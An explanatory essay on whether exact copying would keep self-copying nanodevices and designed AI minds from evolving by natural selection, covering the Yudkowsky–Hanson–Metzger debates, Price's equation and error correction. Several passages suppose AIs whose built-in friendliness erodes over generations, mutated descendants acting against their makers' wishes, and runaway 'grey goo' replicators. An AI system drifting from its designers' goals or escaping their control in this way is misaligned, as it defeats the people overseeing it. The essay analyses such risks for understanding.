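# Would exact copying exempt designed minds and nanodevices from natural selection?

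## Natural selection and the dispute over whether machines would escape it

Natural selection is the process by which a population changes because some heritable characteristics are associated with leaving more copies. Charles Darwin set out the idea in 1859 to explain why plants and animals look designed. Evolution is a broader term for any change over time in a population's heritable characteristics, including change by chance alone. Neither definition is limited to flesh or DNA, and since at least the 1990s writers on the far future of technology have disagreed about whether natural selection would also govern machines that copy themselves. Some hold that any population of competing copiers must evolve, whatever its members are made of. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued otherwise since 1998. His mature argument is that exact copying would leave selection almost nothing to act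 on, and that deliberate design would improve such machines much faster than selection could.

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions in 1970, and biologists and philosophers still start from them. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation). Some kinds must leave more offspring than others (differential fitness). Offspring must resemble their parents in the characteristics that affect how many offspring they leave (heredity). Fitness here means the number of copies or descendants an entity leaves, not its strength or health, and relative fitness is that number divided by the population average.

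A mown lawn shows how this works. Some dandelions have tall flower stalks, while others have inherited short ones that pass under the blade. Suppose that 10 plants in 100 are short, and that each short plant leaves three offspring and each tall plant leaves one. The next generation has 120 plants, 30 of them short, so the short type has risen from 10 per cent of the lawn to 25. Average fitness was 1.2, which gives the short plants a relative fitness of 2.5 and the tall ones about 0.83. If each type keeps leaving the same number of offspring, the short type reaches 50 per cent a generation later, then 75, then 90. This increase depends on heritable variation, meaning differences that parents pass on. If the short plants were short only because they stood in poor soil, their seeds would grow tall on better ground, and mowing would not make short plants more common from one generation to the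 next.

Sorting without heredity is common outside biology. As Yudkowsky (2007) pointed out in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, stars that explode soon after they form are missing from the night sky, so the stars we see are a sample selected for longevity. But stars don't inherit longevity from other stars, so astronomers should not expect to find intricate machinery inside them for burning longer.

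The lawn example has its own limit, because no new trait appeared. Some dandelions had short stalks at the start, and only their share of the population changed. Selection on existing variants can be quick, and here it took the short dandelions from a small minority to nine plants in ten in four generations. A complex adaptation, by contrast, is a working feature with many interdependent parts. In an eye, for example, the lens is of little use without a retina, and the retina is of little use without a nerve to carry its signals. If five genes work only together, and each is present in one animal in ten independently of the rest, one animal in 100,000 has the full set. When that animal mates, most of its young will not inherit all five.

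Selection overcomes this difficulty by building on earlier gains. A part that is useful by itself spreads until nearly every member of the species has it. A mutation that depends on that part then becomes regularly useful for the first time, and it spreads too. Biologists call this process, repeated over many generations, cumulative selection. It requires high copying fidelity, which is how closely a copy matches its original, because later gains cannot build on one that copying errors erase within a few generations.

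"Would machines evolve?" can mean either "Would the mix of machine types ever shift because some types leave more copies?" or "Would selection build new and intricate machinery that nobody had designed?" Much of the dispute over Yudkowsky's argument comes from people answering different versions of the question. In *The Selfish Machine* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, and that a process becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents steer it more from above.

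### The machines in question

The dispute of 1998 to 2007 concerned two kinds of hypothetical machine. A nanodevice is a molecular machine built atom by atom, and the nanodevices in this dispute could copy themselves using surrounding material. "Grey goo", a phrase from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, is the catastrophe in which such devices copy themselves without restraint and turn everything within reach into more copies. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. It might be a single entity or one of many.

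Nobody has built a self-copying nanodevice, but artificial minds of a sort do exist, and they can be copied as files. A trained AI model's responses are determined by numbers called model weights, and anyone who has the file containing them can duplicate it exactly. Developers also make altered descendants. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which changes some or all of its weights. Distillation trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate an existing model's outputs, so it passes on behaviour but not weights. Quantisation stores each weight with less numerical precision, which shrinks the file and slightly changes most of the weights. These operations matter to the dispute because their copying fidelity differs so much, and only plain duplication of a file comes near the exact copying that Yudkowsky imagined.

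### The Extropians list, 1998

The argument began on the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist movement that wanted to overcome human limits through technology. A favourite subject there was the Singularity. *Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, uses the term for the point at which machines more intelligent than humans would make all existing models of the future worthless. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, editor of *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, opened two weeks of debate on the idea to the whole list.

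Yudkowsky was then a self-taught programmer in his late teens who hoped to build a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own design. Hanson told him that selection would act on AIs just as it had on humans. AIs would have "genes" in the sense of things that code for their structure. Some structures would reproduce more than others, so later AIs would carry more of the code for those structures. Hanson said the process might be Lamarckian, with AIs passing improvements acquired during their lifetimes directly to their descendants, but he had no doubt that it would be evolution.

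Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, rejected this on grounds of definition. He wrote that if a single system improving itself counts as Lamarckian evolution, then so does every improvement of anything. An AI that does not reproduce and has no random mutations is not evolving in the biological sense. He did plan to use small evolving processes inside his program to find patterns, but he thought it implausible that anyone would have the computing power to run a thousand competing seed AIs before somebody had enough to build one that could enhance itself. His reply is sound for a machine that stays single, but Hanson's claim concerned populations, and Yudkowsky said little about those beyond guessing that the lone machine would come first.

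In November, a thread about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a singleton returned to the subject of populations. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, explained that a singleton need not be one mind and could contain many independent ones. His concept had more to do with global efficiency. A Darwinian race to colonise space, of the kind Hanson had described, would be wasteful for everybody taken together, so it was incompatible with a singleton. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SI: Singleton and programming*, proposed that ideal efficiency would require a single entity for all the races of all the universes. He thought evolution could polish local details without limit but could not take global patterns into account, and he asked why anybody would spend a million generations evolving code that needed to run only once.

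The Swedish computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, who took the other side, thought that reality is biased towards whatever survives and passes on its information. After the Singularity he expected survival strategies at least as diverse as the ideas now competing in human culture. In his reply, Yudkowsky first raised the doubt that he later developed into an argument. Selection needs differences in survival and reproduction. If every superintelligence worked out the same best strategy, such as expanding in all directions at the speed of light, there might be no such differences between them. Within any one superintelligence, evolution would have to work against the superintelligence's own methods or act on properties it did not care about. Yudkowsky granted that evolution was very powerful by human standards, and said only that he saw no reason to think it could overrun a superintelligence.

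Eugene Leitl, a prolific contributor to the list, asked whether Yudkowsky was saying that evolution would stop, and whether he could support that claim. Leitl envisioned a virtual ecology. Once engineers had found the best possible computing hardware, everything from primitive self-copying programs to godlike intelligences would live on it, and population pressure would drive the hardware to spread outwards and take over more matter. Rational design and Darwinian evolution would both supply novelty. He added that intelligence does not guarantee control, since humans have not brought bacteria, flies or cockroaches under control. He thought a civilisation of identical copies would be the least stable arrangement, because one faulty part of one copy could spread rapidly through the rest.

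Yudkowsky responded by listing each side's assumptions. In his account, Leitl assumed there would be many entities with conflicting goals, and believed that evolution is nearly always the best way to make something robust and that deliberate design is fragile however intelligent the designer. Yudkowsky assumed that sufficiently intelligent minds would converge on the same objectively correct goals, which would remove competition. He considered evolution the best method available in the absence of intelligence. He attributed the fragility of human designs to the narrow attention and low speed of human designers, defects he thought a superintelligence would not share.

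Yudkowsky also had a quantitative answer to the brush fire. He argued that the maximum complexity of a harmful mutation produced by pure error grows only as the logarithm of the available computing power, so the defence against it need grow no faster. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A blind search of N tries can expect to find a particular pattern of about log₂N bits, so 10³⁰ random errors would find one of only about 100 bits. This bound applies to accidents that happen once and leave nothing behind. It does not apply to a mutant that copies itself, because its descendants start with its 100 bits and can add to them through cumulative selection. Yudkowsky's case therefore depended on whether machines could inherit one another's errors, a question he had hardly touched in 1998. His case also rested on the claim that all great minds would converge on one set of goals, and anyone who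 rejected that claim was left with the competition Leitl had described.

Leitl saw evolution as the practical way to make a mind. In *RE: Singularity?*, Leitl (1999) recommended the methods of artificial life and predicted that human-coded AI would never become relevant. But he did not think that evolution must keep producing richer forms forever. In July 1998, in *Re: The Singularity*, he had raised the possibility that grey goo, as the smallest possible replicator, might be a Darwinian dead end from which nothing much more complex could arise.

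Over the next few years, Yudkowsky's stake became clearer as he worked on how to make an AI that would be friendly to human beings and stay so. If selection continues after the designers have finished, the friendliness they built in may not last. Leitl (2000) guessed that Yudkowsky avoided evolutionary algorithms because he wanted a friendly AI, and agreed with him that a mind produced that way was extremely unlikely to be friendly. In *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* (January 2001), Goertzel was ready to believe that the first AIs able to replicate without human help would want their offspring to be friendly too, but he rather doubted that this would still be true of the 99th generation after them.

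### Metzger and the comparison with gravitation, 2004

By 2004 the fear of an unwelcome evolutionary future had reached academic philosophy. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) described scenarios in which unrestrained evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being worth caring about. In January 2004, Yudkowsky and Perry Metzger, a programmer and computer-security specialist, were arguing in a thread entitled "Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence" on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had founded for discussing the most extreme technological prospects.

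Metzger had written that trying to get rid of Darwinian evolution would be like trying to get rid of gravitation. He argued that there is selection pressure wherever resources are limited and several competing actors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that a noticeable amount of selection pressure also requires frequent death, substantial variation in both characteristics and reproductive fitness, a correlation between the two, and many generations of repetition.

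In *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, posted on 4 January, Metzger (2004) disputed nearly every item on the list. He denied that selection needs frequent death or very many generations. He expected future entities to design their descendants, so the link between heritable characteristics and fitness would matter less than it does in the DNA world. He wrote that variation arises with time and that only a little is needed at the start. Even different experiences might give some otherwise similar entities an edge. He added that differences in fitness need not be large, because small advantages compound.

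The arithmetic supports him on that last point. A type that leaves one per cent more descendants per generation than its rivals will multiply about 21,000-fold relative to them over a thousand generations. But this calculation assumes that the advantage stays intact throughout and that reproduction continues for that many generations, and Yudkowsky's longer list included both conditions.

Metzger wrote that companies, societies and investment strategies all evolve without genes. He expected intelligence to guide much of the design of the future, with competition and scarcity still tempering the results, much as they do now. He also asked why the idea that evolution might continue provoked such vitriol in Yudkowsky. On a generous reading, the two men were not far apart, since Metzger was defending the existence of selection pressure and Yudkowsky was disputing its size. The comparison with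 gravitation obscures this difference, because gravity is also always present but often far too weak to matter, as with the attraction between two people in a room.

### The post of 17 November 2007

Yudkowsky took this up nearly four years later, in November 2007, on Overcoming Bias, a blog that he and Hanson both wrote for at the time. He was partway through a series of posts on evolutionary biology, which he wrote partly to stop people crediting evolution with more than it can do. In *The Wonder of Evolution*, he warned that anyone who overpraises evolution to defend it against creationists is being inaccurate.

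*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, published on 17 November, applied the same discipline to Metzger, whom it quotes at the start. The quotation includes the gravitation remark and predicts that the laws of physics and the rules of mathematics will not cease to apply and that nature will merely move up a level. Yudkowsky objected that this reasoning is qualitative and that Metzger should ask how much selection pressure there would be. To answer that question, he used Price's equation, a formula from population biology that relates the change in a population's average characteristic to differences in reproduction. He counted a process as an evolution only if selection accumulates far enough to produce complex adaptations, a much higher bar than a change in the mix of plants on a mown lawn.

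The post also leaves out superintelligence and the theory that great minds converge on the same goals. Yudkowsky now argued from corporations, which compete, die and sometimes have offspring that resemble them only loosely, and from nanodevices, which might copy themselves almost perfectly and need no intelligence. The 1998 version had rested on a conjecture about the morals of superintelligences. The new case was easier to test because it rested on quantities that one can at least estimate, such as error rates and numbers of generations.

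His greatest fear about grey goo was that it might consume the whole Earth and then stay unchanged until the Sun died, with nothing interesting happening afterwards.

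## The argument and the equation behind it

Yudkowsky made his case in two places. The 2007 post is about corporations and nanodevices. His claim about superintelligences comes from the SL4 thread of January 2004, in lines that Metzger quoted to answer them. In those lines he lists conditions for selection pressure, adds that natural selection uses up the variation it depends on, and asserts that intelligence is "a vastly faster optimization process", but he does not mention exact copying. To conclude that exact copying would exempt artificial minds from natural selection, a reader has to combine the two texts.

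Joined together, they give an argument with four premises:

1. Natural selection produces complex adaptations only where copiers differ substantially in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce, where those differences stay correlated, where inheritance is faithful over many generations, and where new copies keep replacing a large part of the population. Yudkowsky listed conditions of this kind in both texts, though he did not write "only" in either.
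2. Machines that copy themselves with error correction will have almost no heritable variation. Yudkowsky argued this in the 2007 post, about nanodevices.
3. Such machines will go through few generations, because they will soon run out of material and will seldom die and free some up. This also comes from the 2007 post and concerns nanodevices, although frequent death was already on the 2004 list.
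4. Intelligence improves a design much faster than selection can. This comes from the 2004 thread and concerns superintelligences.

The conclusion is that natural selection will not give designed machines new complex adaptations, and that any complex features they have will come from design.

Yudkowsky gave his reasons for the claim about speed in a companion post, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. Cumulative selection needs about a thousand generations for each part, so it takes millions of years to build a new complex adaptation, while a human programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

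Grey goo needs no intelligence, so the argument about nanodevices relies on there being little variation and few generations. The argument about minds relies mainly on the speed of design, since a superintelligence might prefer rewriting itself to copying itself. Later writers have added the claim that minds, too, would copy themselves exactly. Under *intelligence or evolution*, a post on the Alignment Forum, one commenter estimates that preventing every future mutation would require perhaps 0.001 per cent extra storage. A superintelligence would gladly accept that, the commenter argues, because a mutated descendant might do something its maker did not want. But another commenter predicts that a "smallish number" of rival superintelligences, each with its goals intact, would expand together as a squabbling mess. These rivals could differ in how fast they expand, and selection could act on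 that difference even if none of them mutated.

### Sufficient conditions and necessary ones

*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* ends with a list of seven properties:

- things that replicate
- substantial variation in their characteristics
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce
- a lasting correlation between the characteristics and reproduction
- high-fidelity inheritance over a long range
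- frequent birth of a significant fraction of the breeding population
- the continuation of all this through many iterations

Yudkowsky claims that a population with all seven properties will undergo enough cumulative selection to produce complex adaptations. His argument about nanodevices depends on a different claim, that a population lacking any one of them will not produce complex adaptations, and this does not follow from the first. Flour, water, yeast and a hot oven are enough for a baker to make bread, but a baker without yeast can still make soda bread.

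In the body of the post, Yudkowsky does treat some of the conditions as necessary. For instance, he writes that evolution needs the repeated death of a substantial fraction of the population. Readers have taken the whole list that way. A summary from the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site that later housed his posts, lists the conditions as requirements. The summary, which appears in *[SEQ RERUN] No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, also requires continuing sources of new variation, which is not one of the original seven conditions. The addition matters because error correction would shut off those sources.

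Textbooks usually do state necessary conditions, but only for natural selection to operate at all. A university course page, *Ridley, Chapter 4*, lists the four that the zoologist Mark Ridley considers necessary, which are reproduction and Lewontin's three. It adds excess reproduction and finite resources as conditions for a struggle for existence, and states that there is no single best way to write such a list. None of Ridley's four conditions has a qualifier such as "substantial", "high-fidelity" or "frequent".

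The adjectives are the hard part of Yudkowsky's list. Selection requires variation, differences in reproduction and a correlation between the two, and it provably does nothing if any one of them is entirely absent. But no threshold separates substantial variation from insubstantial variation. An advantage half as large takes roughly twice as many generations to spread, and a population that has the time will end up in the same place. The conditions are better treated as factors in a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. If one factor is merely small, the others may make up for it. So the first premise is true in a quantitative form, which is that complex adaptations require a large amount of cumulative selection. Whether designed machines would fall short of that amount depends on numbers, as Yudkowsky had told Metzger.

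The answer also depends on what people build. One commenter under the 2007 post conceded that some of their earlier statements had been a bit too absolute, but thought it might still be extremely difficult to keep the conditions from holding in the future.

### Three conclusions of different strength

"Selection will not act on these machines" could mean that the population will not change at all, that no new complex adaptations will arise, or that no change will occur that matters to anyone. The 2007 argument supports only the claim about complex adaptations.

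In the 2004 text, Yudkowsky gave conditions for "a noticeable amount of selection pressure", but in the 2007 text he gave conditions for complex adaptations. The later claim is easier to defend and rules out less.

One reader pointed out a limit of the argument in the comments. The reader accepted that the seven conditions may be necessary for complex structures to evolve, but described a population of nanodevices that copy themselves until a separate circuit switches replication off. Suppose a mutation in one device leaves its offspring without a working circuit. They keep copying themselves exponentially, and the result is grey goo. This takes one step of selection and no new complex structure, since the mutant has one fewer working part than its parent.

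The same reader gave a second example, based on Hanson's work on space colonisation. Colonists that burn up shared resources to expand faster can come to dominate the frontier even if their type is very rare at the start. Error correction would help in the first example if it stopped the mutation or kept it from being inherited, but it wouldn't help in the second, because the fast-expanding type is there from the start and exact copying preserves it.

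### Price's equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation that can be used to measure selection. Yudkowsky's 2007 post uses its short form, in which the change in a population's average characteristic equals the covariance between that characteristic and relative fitness. He mentions that a correction is sometimes necessary but does not write it out. Copying fidelity is in that correction, so the steps below derive the full equation, following Gardner (2020), *Price's equation made clear*.

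Start with a population of parents and the population of their offspring. For each type of parent, labelled i, let qᵢ be its share of the parents, and let qᵢ′ be the share of the offspring that descend from it. The relative fitness of the type is then wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ, and the average of w over all the parents is always 1. Let zᵢ be the value of some characteristic in type i, such as height. Let Δzᵢ be the amount by which the offspring of type i differ from their parent, on average. The change in the population's average characteristic, Δz̄, is the offspring average minus the parent average:

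Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ′(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Since qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ, the right-hand side separates into two parts:

Δz̄ = (Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ) + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

The part in brackets is the average of w times z, minus the average of z. Because the average of w is 1, this equals the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of covariance. The last sum is an average over the parents, for which the usual symbol is E. So

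Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Gardner calls the first term selection and the second transmission. The selection term is positive when parents with more of the characteristic also leave more offspring. The transmission term covers everything that makes offspring differ from their parents, and it weights each parent by its fitness. A parent that reproduces little therefore contributes little to this term, however badly it transmits its characteristics (*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, 2011).

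In the lawn example, let z be 1 for a short dandelion and 0 for a tall one, so that the average of z is the proportion of short plants, which was 0.1. Short plants had a relative fitness of 2.5, so the covariance is 0.1 × 2.5 − 0.1 = 0.15. If short plants have short offspring, the transmission term is zero and the short type rises from 10 per cent of the lawn to 25, as before. If they were short only because of poor soil and all their seeds grow tall, Δz is −1 for each short plant, and the transmission term is 0.1 × 2.5 × (−1) = −0.25. The total change is then −0.10, so the next generation has no short dandelions. Selection was equally strong in both cases, but in the second, transmission undid its effect.

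Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that qᵢ′, which is easy to misread, counts offspring by their parentage and not by their own type. A mutant child of a short dandelion still counts among the descendants of short dandelions, and the equation records its difference under transmission. The same is true of a machine whose parent redesigned it on purpose. Price's equation has no separate term for intelligence, so the transmission term includes both accidental changes and deliberate improvements.

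Only relative fitness appears in the equation. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary "Frodo gene" that saves its whole species from extinction. The gene does not become more common, because it benefits carriers and non-carriers equally. Likewise, a machine does not increase its share of the population by discovering a new energy source and giving all its competitors access to it.

### How small differences limit selection

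The case for compressing variation depends on the fact that the covariance of two quantities cannot be larger than the product of their standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical distance of a quantity from its average. More exactly, it is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance.

The proof is short. Measure fitness and the characteristic from their averages, each in units of its own standard deviation, and call the results a and b. By construction the averages of a² and b² are both 1. The square (a − b)² is never negative, so its average, 2 − 2E(ab), cannot be negative either, and E(ab) can be at most 1. The same reasoning with (a + b)² shows that it cannot be below −1. E(ab) is the correlation between the two quantities. Going back to the original units,

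Cov(w, z) = correlation × SD(w) × SD(z)

and because the correlation never exceeds 1, the covariance never exceeds SD(w) × SD(z). Even a perfect correlation cannot produce much selection when the differences are tiny.

Yudkowsky illustrated this point with two quantities that might correlate strongly although one ranges from 0 to 9 and the other only from 50.0001 to 50.0009. His post mistakenly describes correlation as covariance divided by variance. Covariance divided by the variance of the characteristic is the slope of the best straight line relating fitness to the characteristic. This mistake doesn't weaken his argument. Gardner writes the selection term as the slope multiplied by the variance of the characteristic, and sees this as Darwin's original reasoning, that selection occurs when a characteristic varies and the variation is associated with fitness.

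In a hypothetical large population of self-copying machines, four designs are equally common and differ only in the area of their solar collectors, which is 8, 9, 11 or 12 square micrometres. A larger collector gathers more energy, and each machine makes as many copies before it wears out as its collector has square micrometres. The average machine makes 10 copies, so the relative fitnesses are 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. The variance in area is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5, and the slope is 0.1 because each extra square micrometre adds 0.1 to relative fitness. The covariance is their product, 0.25, so if the copies are exact, the average area rises from 10 to 10.25 in one generation. A direct count gives the same average, since four parents, one of each design, leave 40 offspring whose collectors total 64 + 81 + 121 + 144 = 410 square micrometres.

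If the designs are a thousand times closer together, with areas of 9.998, 9.999, 10.001 and 10.002, and the number of copies still depends on area in the same way, the differences in fitness also shrink a thousandfold. The correlation between area and fitness is still perfect, so the covariance is the product of the two standard deviations. It therefore shrinks a millionfold, to 0.00000025.

The differences in area could also shrink while the differences in reproduction stay as large as before. This would happen if, for example, the machinery had a threshold at almost exactly 10 square micrometres, and a machine's output depended on how far its area was above or below that threshold. The correlation is again perfect, but the covariance now shrinks only a thousandfold.

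| Population | SD of area | SD of relative fitness | Change in average area | Share of the most prolific design after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.58 | 0.158 | 0.25 | 30% |
| Areas 1,000 times closer, copies still in proportion to area | 0.00158 | 0.000158 | 0.00000025 | 25.005% |
| Areas 1,000 times closer, reproduction as unequal as before | 0.00158 | 0.158 | 0.00025 | 30% |

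The last column shows a weakness in the argument from compressed variation. In the third population the average area barely changes, yet the most prolific design spreads exactly as fast as it did in the original. Keeping machines physically alike limits selection only if small physical differences cause small differences in reproduction. That is probably true of many faults, but not of the cut-off circuit, where a very small defect is the difference between a machine that stops copying itself and one that never does. A designer who wants to prevent selection should therefore worry less about how similar the machines are than about whether any of them can outbreed the rest.

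### Copying fidelity is not the same as variation

If copying is exact, offspring do not differ from their parents, so every Δzᵢ is zero and the transmission term disappears, leaving Δz̄ = Cov(w, z). Removing that term does not reduce the covariance. *The Price equation program* (2018) works through the simplest case, in which each individual is type 0 or type 1 and transmission never changes its type. The change in the frequency of type 1 then equals the covariance between type and fitness.

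Of the four designs of machine, the one with the largest collector starts with 25 per cent of the population. If the copies stay exact, the relative advantages stay the same, and random scrapping keeps the total number constant, its share rises to 67 per cent after ten generations and almost 99 per cent after fifty. The average collector area rises towards 12 square micrometres but cannot exceed it, because no machine has ever had a larger collector and exact copying will never produce one.

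In a 2004 exchange, Yudkowsky remarked that selection uses up variation, and Metzger replied that he did not see this in the real world, where he saw billions of species. Yudkowsky's description fits the four designs, which selection reduces almost to one. Life on Earth is different because mutation keeps supplying new variants and because species in different habitats do not all compete for the same place. Error correction would cut off the supply of new variants, but it would not remove those present at the start.

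Poor copying often weakens the effect of selection. Suppose the machines copy their collectors badly, so that each copy falls halfway back towards the average of 10. A parent of 12 has offspring of 11, and a parent of 8 has offspring of 9. The selection term is still 0.25, but the transmission term is now −0.125, so the average area rises only half as much as with exact copying. *Natural selection. III* describes a general pattern in which selection improves a trait and imperfect transmission often degrades it until the two balance.

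The neuroscientist Harris (2026) gives a more extreme version in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. He reviews a standard model of biological evolution in which a genotype's fitness falls on all sides of a peak and mutation scatters offspring around their parents. If the typical mutation is as wide as the peak and the organism varies in only one dimension, his formula gives the population a long-run growth rate of about 62 per cent of the peak fitness. With ten dimensions the figure is below 1 per cent, because almost every child is less fit than its parent. Lineages on a lower but broader peak can then win, which biologists call survival of the flattest. Perfect copying removes this penalty, so the lineage on the highest peak already occupied wins.

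So high-fidelity copying can coexist with plenty of variation or with none. If a factory releases a billion exact copies of one design, there are no differences for selection to act on. Selection can act very efficiently when a hundred factories each release exact copies of a rival design, and accurate copying will preserve the changes it produces. Yudkowsky himself lists high-fidelity inheritance among the conditions that favour evolution. His argument about exact copying therefore also requires that the machines are nearly identical to begin with and that nothing later adds heritable differences.

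Deliberate redesign could make offspring differ from their parents. Suppose that engineers enlarge every new collector by 3 square micrometres. The transmission term becomes 3, and selection contributes only 0.25 of a total rise of 3.25, or one-thirteenth. This example puts the premise about the speed of design into Price's terms. But its offspring differ greatly from their parents, which exact copying rules out. Both premises can be true only if copying is exact between upgrades. Even then, the upgrade in this example enlarges every design's collector equally, so the original differences between designs remain.

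### Fisher's theorem

The characteristic in Price's equation can be anything measurable, including fitness itself. Write f for the number of copies a type leaves and f̄ for the population average, so that relative fitness is w = f/f̄. With exact copying and constant conditions, each type's f stays the same from one generation to the next, and the transmission term is zero. Putting f in place of z gives

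Δf̄ = Cov(f/f̄, f) = Var(f)/f̄

A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness can never fall. This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* lists the theorem among several classic results that follow from Price's equation. In the population of four designs, the variance in the number of copies is 2.5 and the average is 10, so average fitness should rise by 0.25, and it does.

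In the theorem, variation in fitness sets the speed of selection. Average fitness stays constant if all the machines reproduce equally, and otherwise rises until only the fittest type is left. Harris notes that the maximum is the highest fitness present in the original population. A population of machines that copy themselves exactly can therefore change, since its average fitness can rise to that maximum. But it cannot go beyond the best design it started with, so selection alone will not give it new machinery.

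The theorem requires that mutation be absent or very rare, and exact copying comes closer to meeting that requirement than reproduction in any living thing. Harris argues that AIs that design their own successors would fall far short of it, because a successor might have little in common with its parent. In his model, programs determine what their descendants are like, and humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Fitness need not increase in this model, and it can fall to zero if every program designs exactly one successor and each is worse than the last.

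He then adds the assumptions that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself, which he calls "locking". Under these assumptions, fitness converges on the highest value that any reachable design has. Faithful copying in the model lets selection keep a good design once one has appeared. The model is abstract, and Harris acknowledges that it leaves out communication between AIs, but it gives a clear case in which exact copying and continual redesign together make selection more reliable.

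### One generation at a time

Price's equation is an identity, derived from definitions by rearranging terms. It is true of any two populations whose members can be matched as parents and offspring, so it cannot predict anything by itself. Calculating the covariance requires knowing how many offspring each parent left. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* calculates both terms on the right-hand side for an example about songs and the people who influenced each singer. Both are calculated from information already known, and the covariance may be different in the next cultural generation.

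Some critics think this makes the equation worthless. The economist Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one goal more than your opponent. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that information, and that the equation's value lies in defining selection. Frank similarly argues that ordinary models in population genetics can follow a population through many generations because they assume more at the outset, and that Price's equation could do the same with the same assumptions. In the dispute about machines, the equation can therefore be used to identify what Yudkowsky and Metzger needed to measure, but not to decide which of them was right.

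A second population of machines illustrates the difficulty. Ten in every eleven have collectors of 9.5 square micrometres, and the eleventh has a collector of 15. The average area is 10 and the variance is 2.5, exactly as in the population of four designs. If each machine again makes as many copies as its collector has square micrometres, the first generation raises the average to 10.25 in both populations. The second generation raises it to about 10.49 in the population of four designs and about 10.60 in the other, and in the long run the averages approach 12 and 15 respectively. The starting mean and variance are not enough to predict this difference, because the variance of the next generation depends on how lopsided the present one is. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* states the problem in general form, noting that following an average through time requires the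 covariance, which depends on quantities of higher order.

Low variance at the start does not guarantee that a population will stay nearly unchanged. Suppose that one machine in a million leaves twice as many copies as each of its rivals, and that its descendants inherit the advantage. The standard deviation of fitness is about 0.001, and so is that of the type (counting the fast copier as 1 and the others as 0). The product of the two limits the rise in the fast copiers' share to about one part in a million in the first generation, and the share rises by that much. But the limit nearly doubles with each of the early generations. If nothing interrupts the process, the fast copiers are half the population after 20 generations and more than 99 per cent after 27. Yudkowsky's premise therefore protects a population of machines only if variation stays low, which depends on how often a copying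 mistake produces a faster copier whose own copies inherit the mistake.

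## How error correction keeps copying mistakes from being inherited

A copying mistake matters to selection only if later copies inherit it. To keep a population of machines from evolving, engineers can therefore make mistakes rarer or stop a machine that has one from passing it on. Ordinary computers can already do both when they store or send a file.

### Repairing, checking and copying again

Repair depends on redundancy, meaning extra bits that would be unnecessary if nothing went wrong. In the simplest scheme, the machine writes every bit three times and uses the majority value when it reads the bit back. If each stored bit has one chance in a million of flipping, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least two of the three flip, which happens about three times in a trillion. Error-correcting codes give comparable protection with much less extra storage. They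 add check bits, each of which records whether a particular group of data bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. When a bit flips, some check bits no longer match their groups, and the pattern of mismatches identifies the bit to flip back. Memory for servers commonly has eight check bits for every 64 bits of data, enough to correct any one flipped bit and detect any two.

In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that suitable codes can make the error rate as low as anyone likes if they add enough redundancy for the amount of noise. Tom Schneider (1991), of the US National Cancer Institute, cited the theorem in a newsgroup discussion about keeping nanomachines from mutating. He assumed that radiation and heat would always cause some errors, and thought that encoding the instructions was a better remedy than comparing several copies.

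Because the error rate never reaches zero, a well-designed system also checks each copy using a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file. A cryptographic hash is a kind of checksum, often 256 bits long, that comes out very different if even one bit of the file changes. The receiving machine calculates the hash of its copy and compares it with the hash of the original. If the two differ, it discards the copy and requests another.

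Suppose that a machine's complete description fills one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and that after repair one bit in 10¹⁵ is still wrong. The expected number of errors per copy is 8 × 10¹² × 10⁻¹⁵ = 0.008, so about one copy in 125 contains a mistake. Without a further check, a billion copies would include some eight million altered ones, any of which could pass its alteration on. Comparing hashes lets the machines reject these copies, because an accidentally altered file has the same 256-bit hash as the original with a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or roughly 10⁻⁷⁷. Even if the machines made one copy for every atom in the Earth, the expected number of altered copies that passed the check would be less than 10⁻²⁸. The machines would have to repeat about one copy in 125 and take time to calculate the hashes.

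The real failure rate of such a system will be much higher than 10⁻⁷⁷, because other parts of it will fail much more often. A faulty processor might falsely report a match, or a file might change after passing the check. The reference hash also has to come from the original file. If a parent whose file has changed calculates a new hash and passes both to its offspring, the two will match and the offspring will inherit the mistake.

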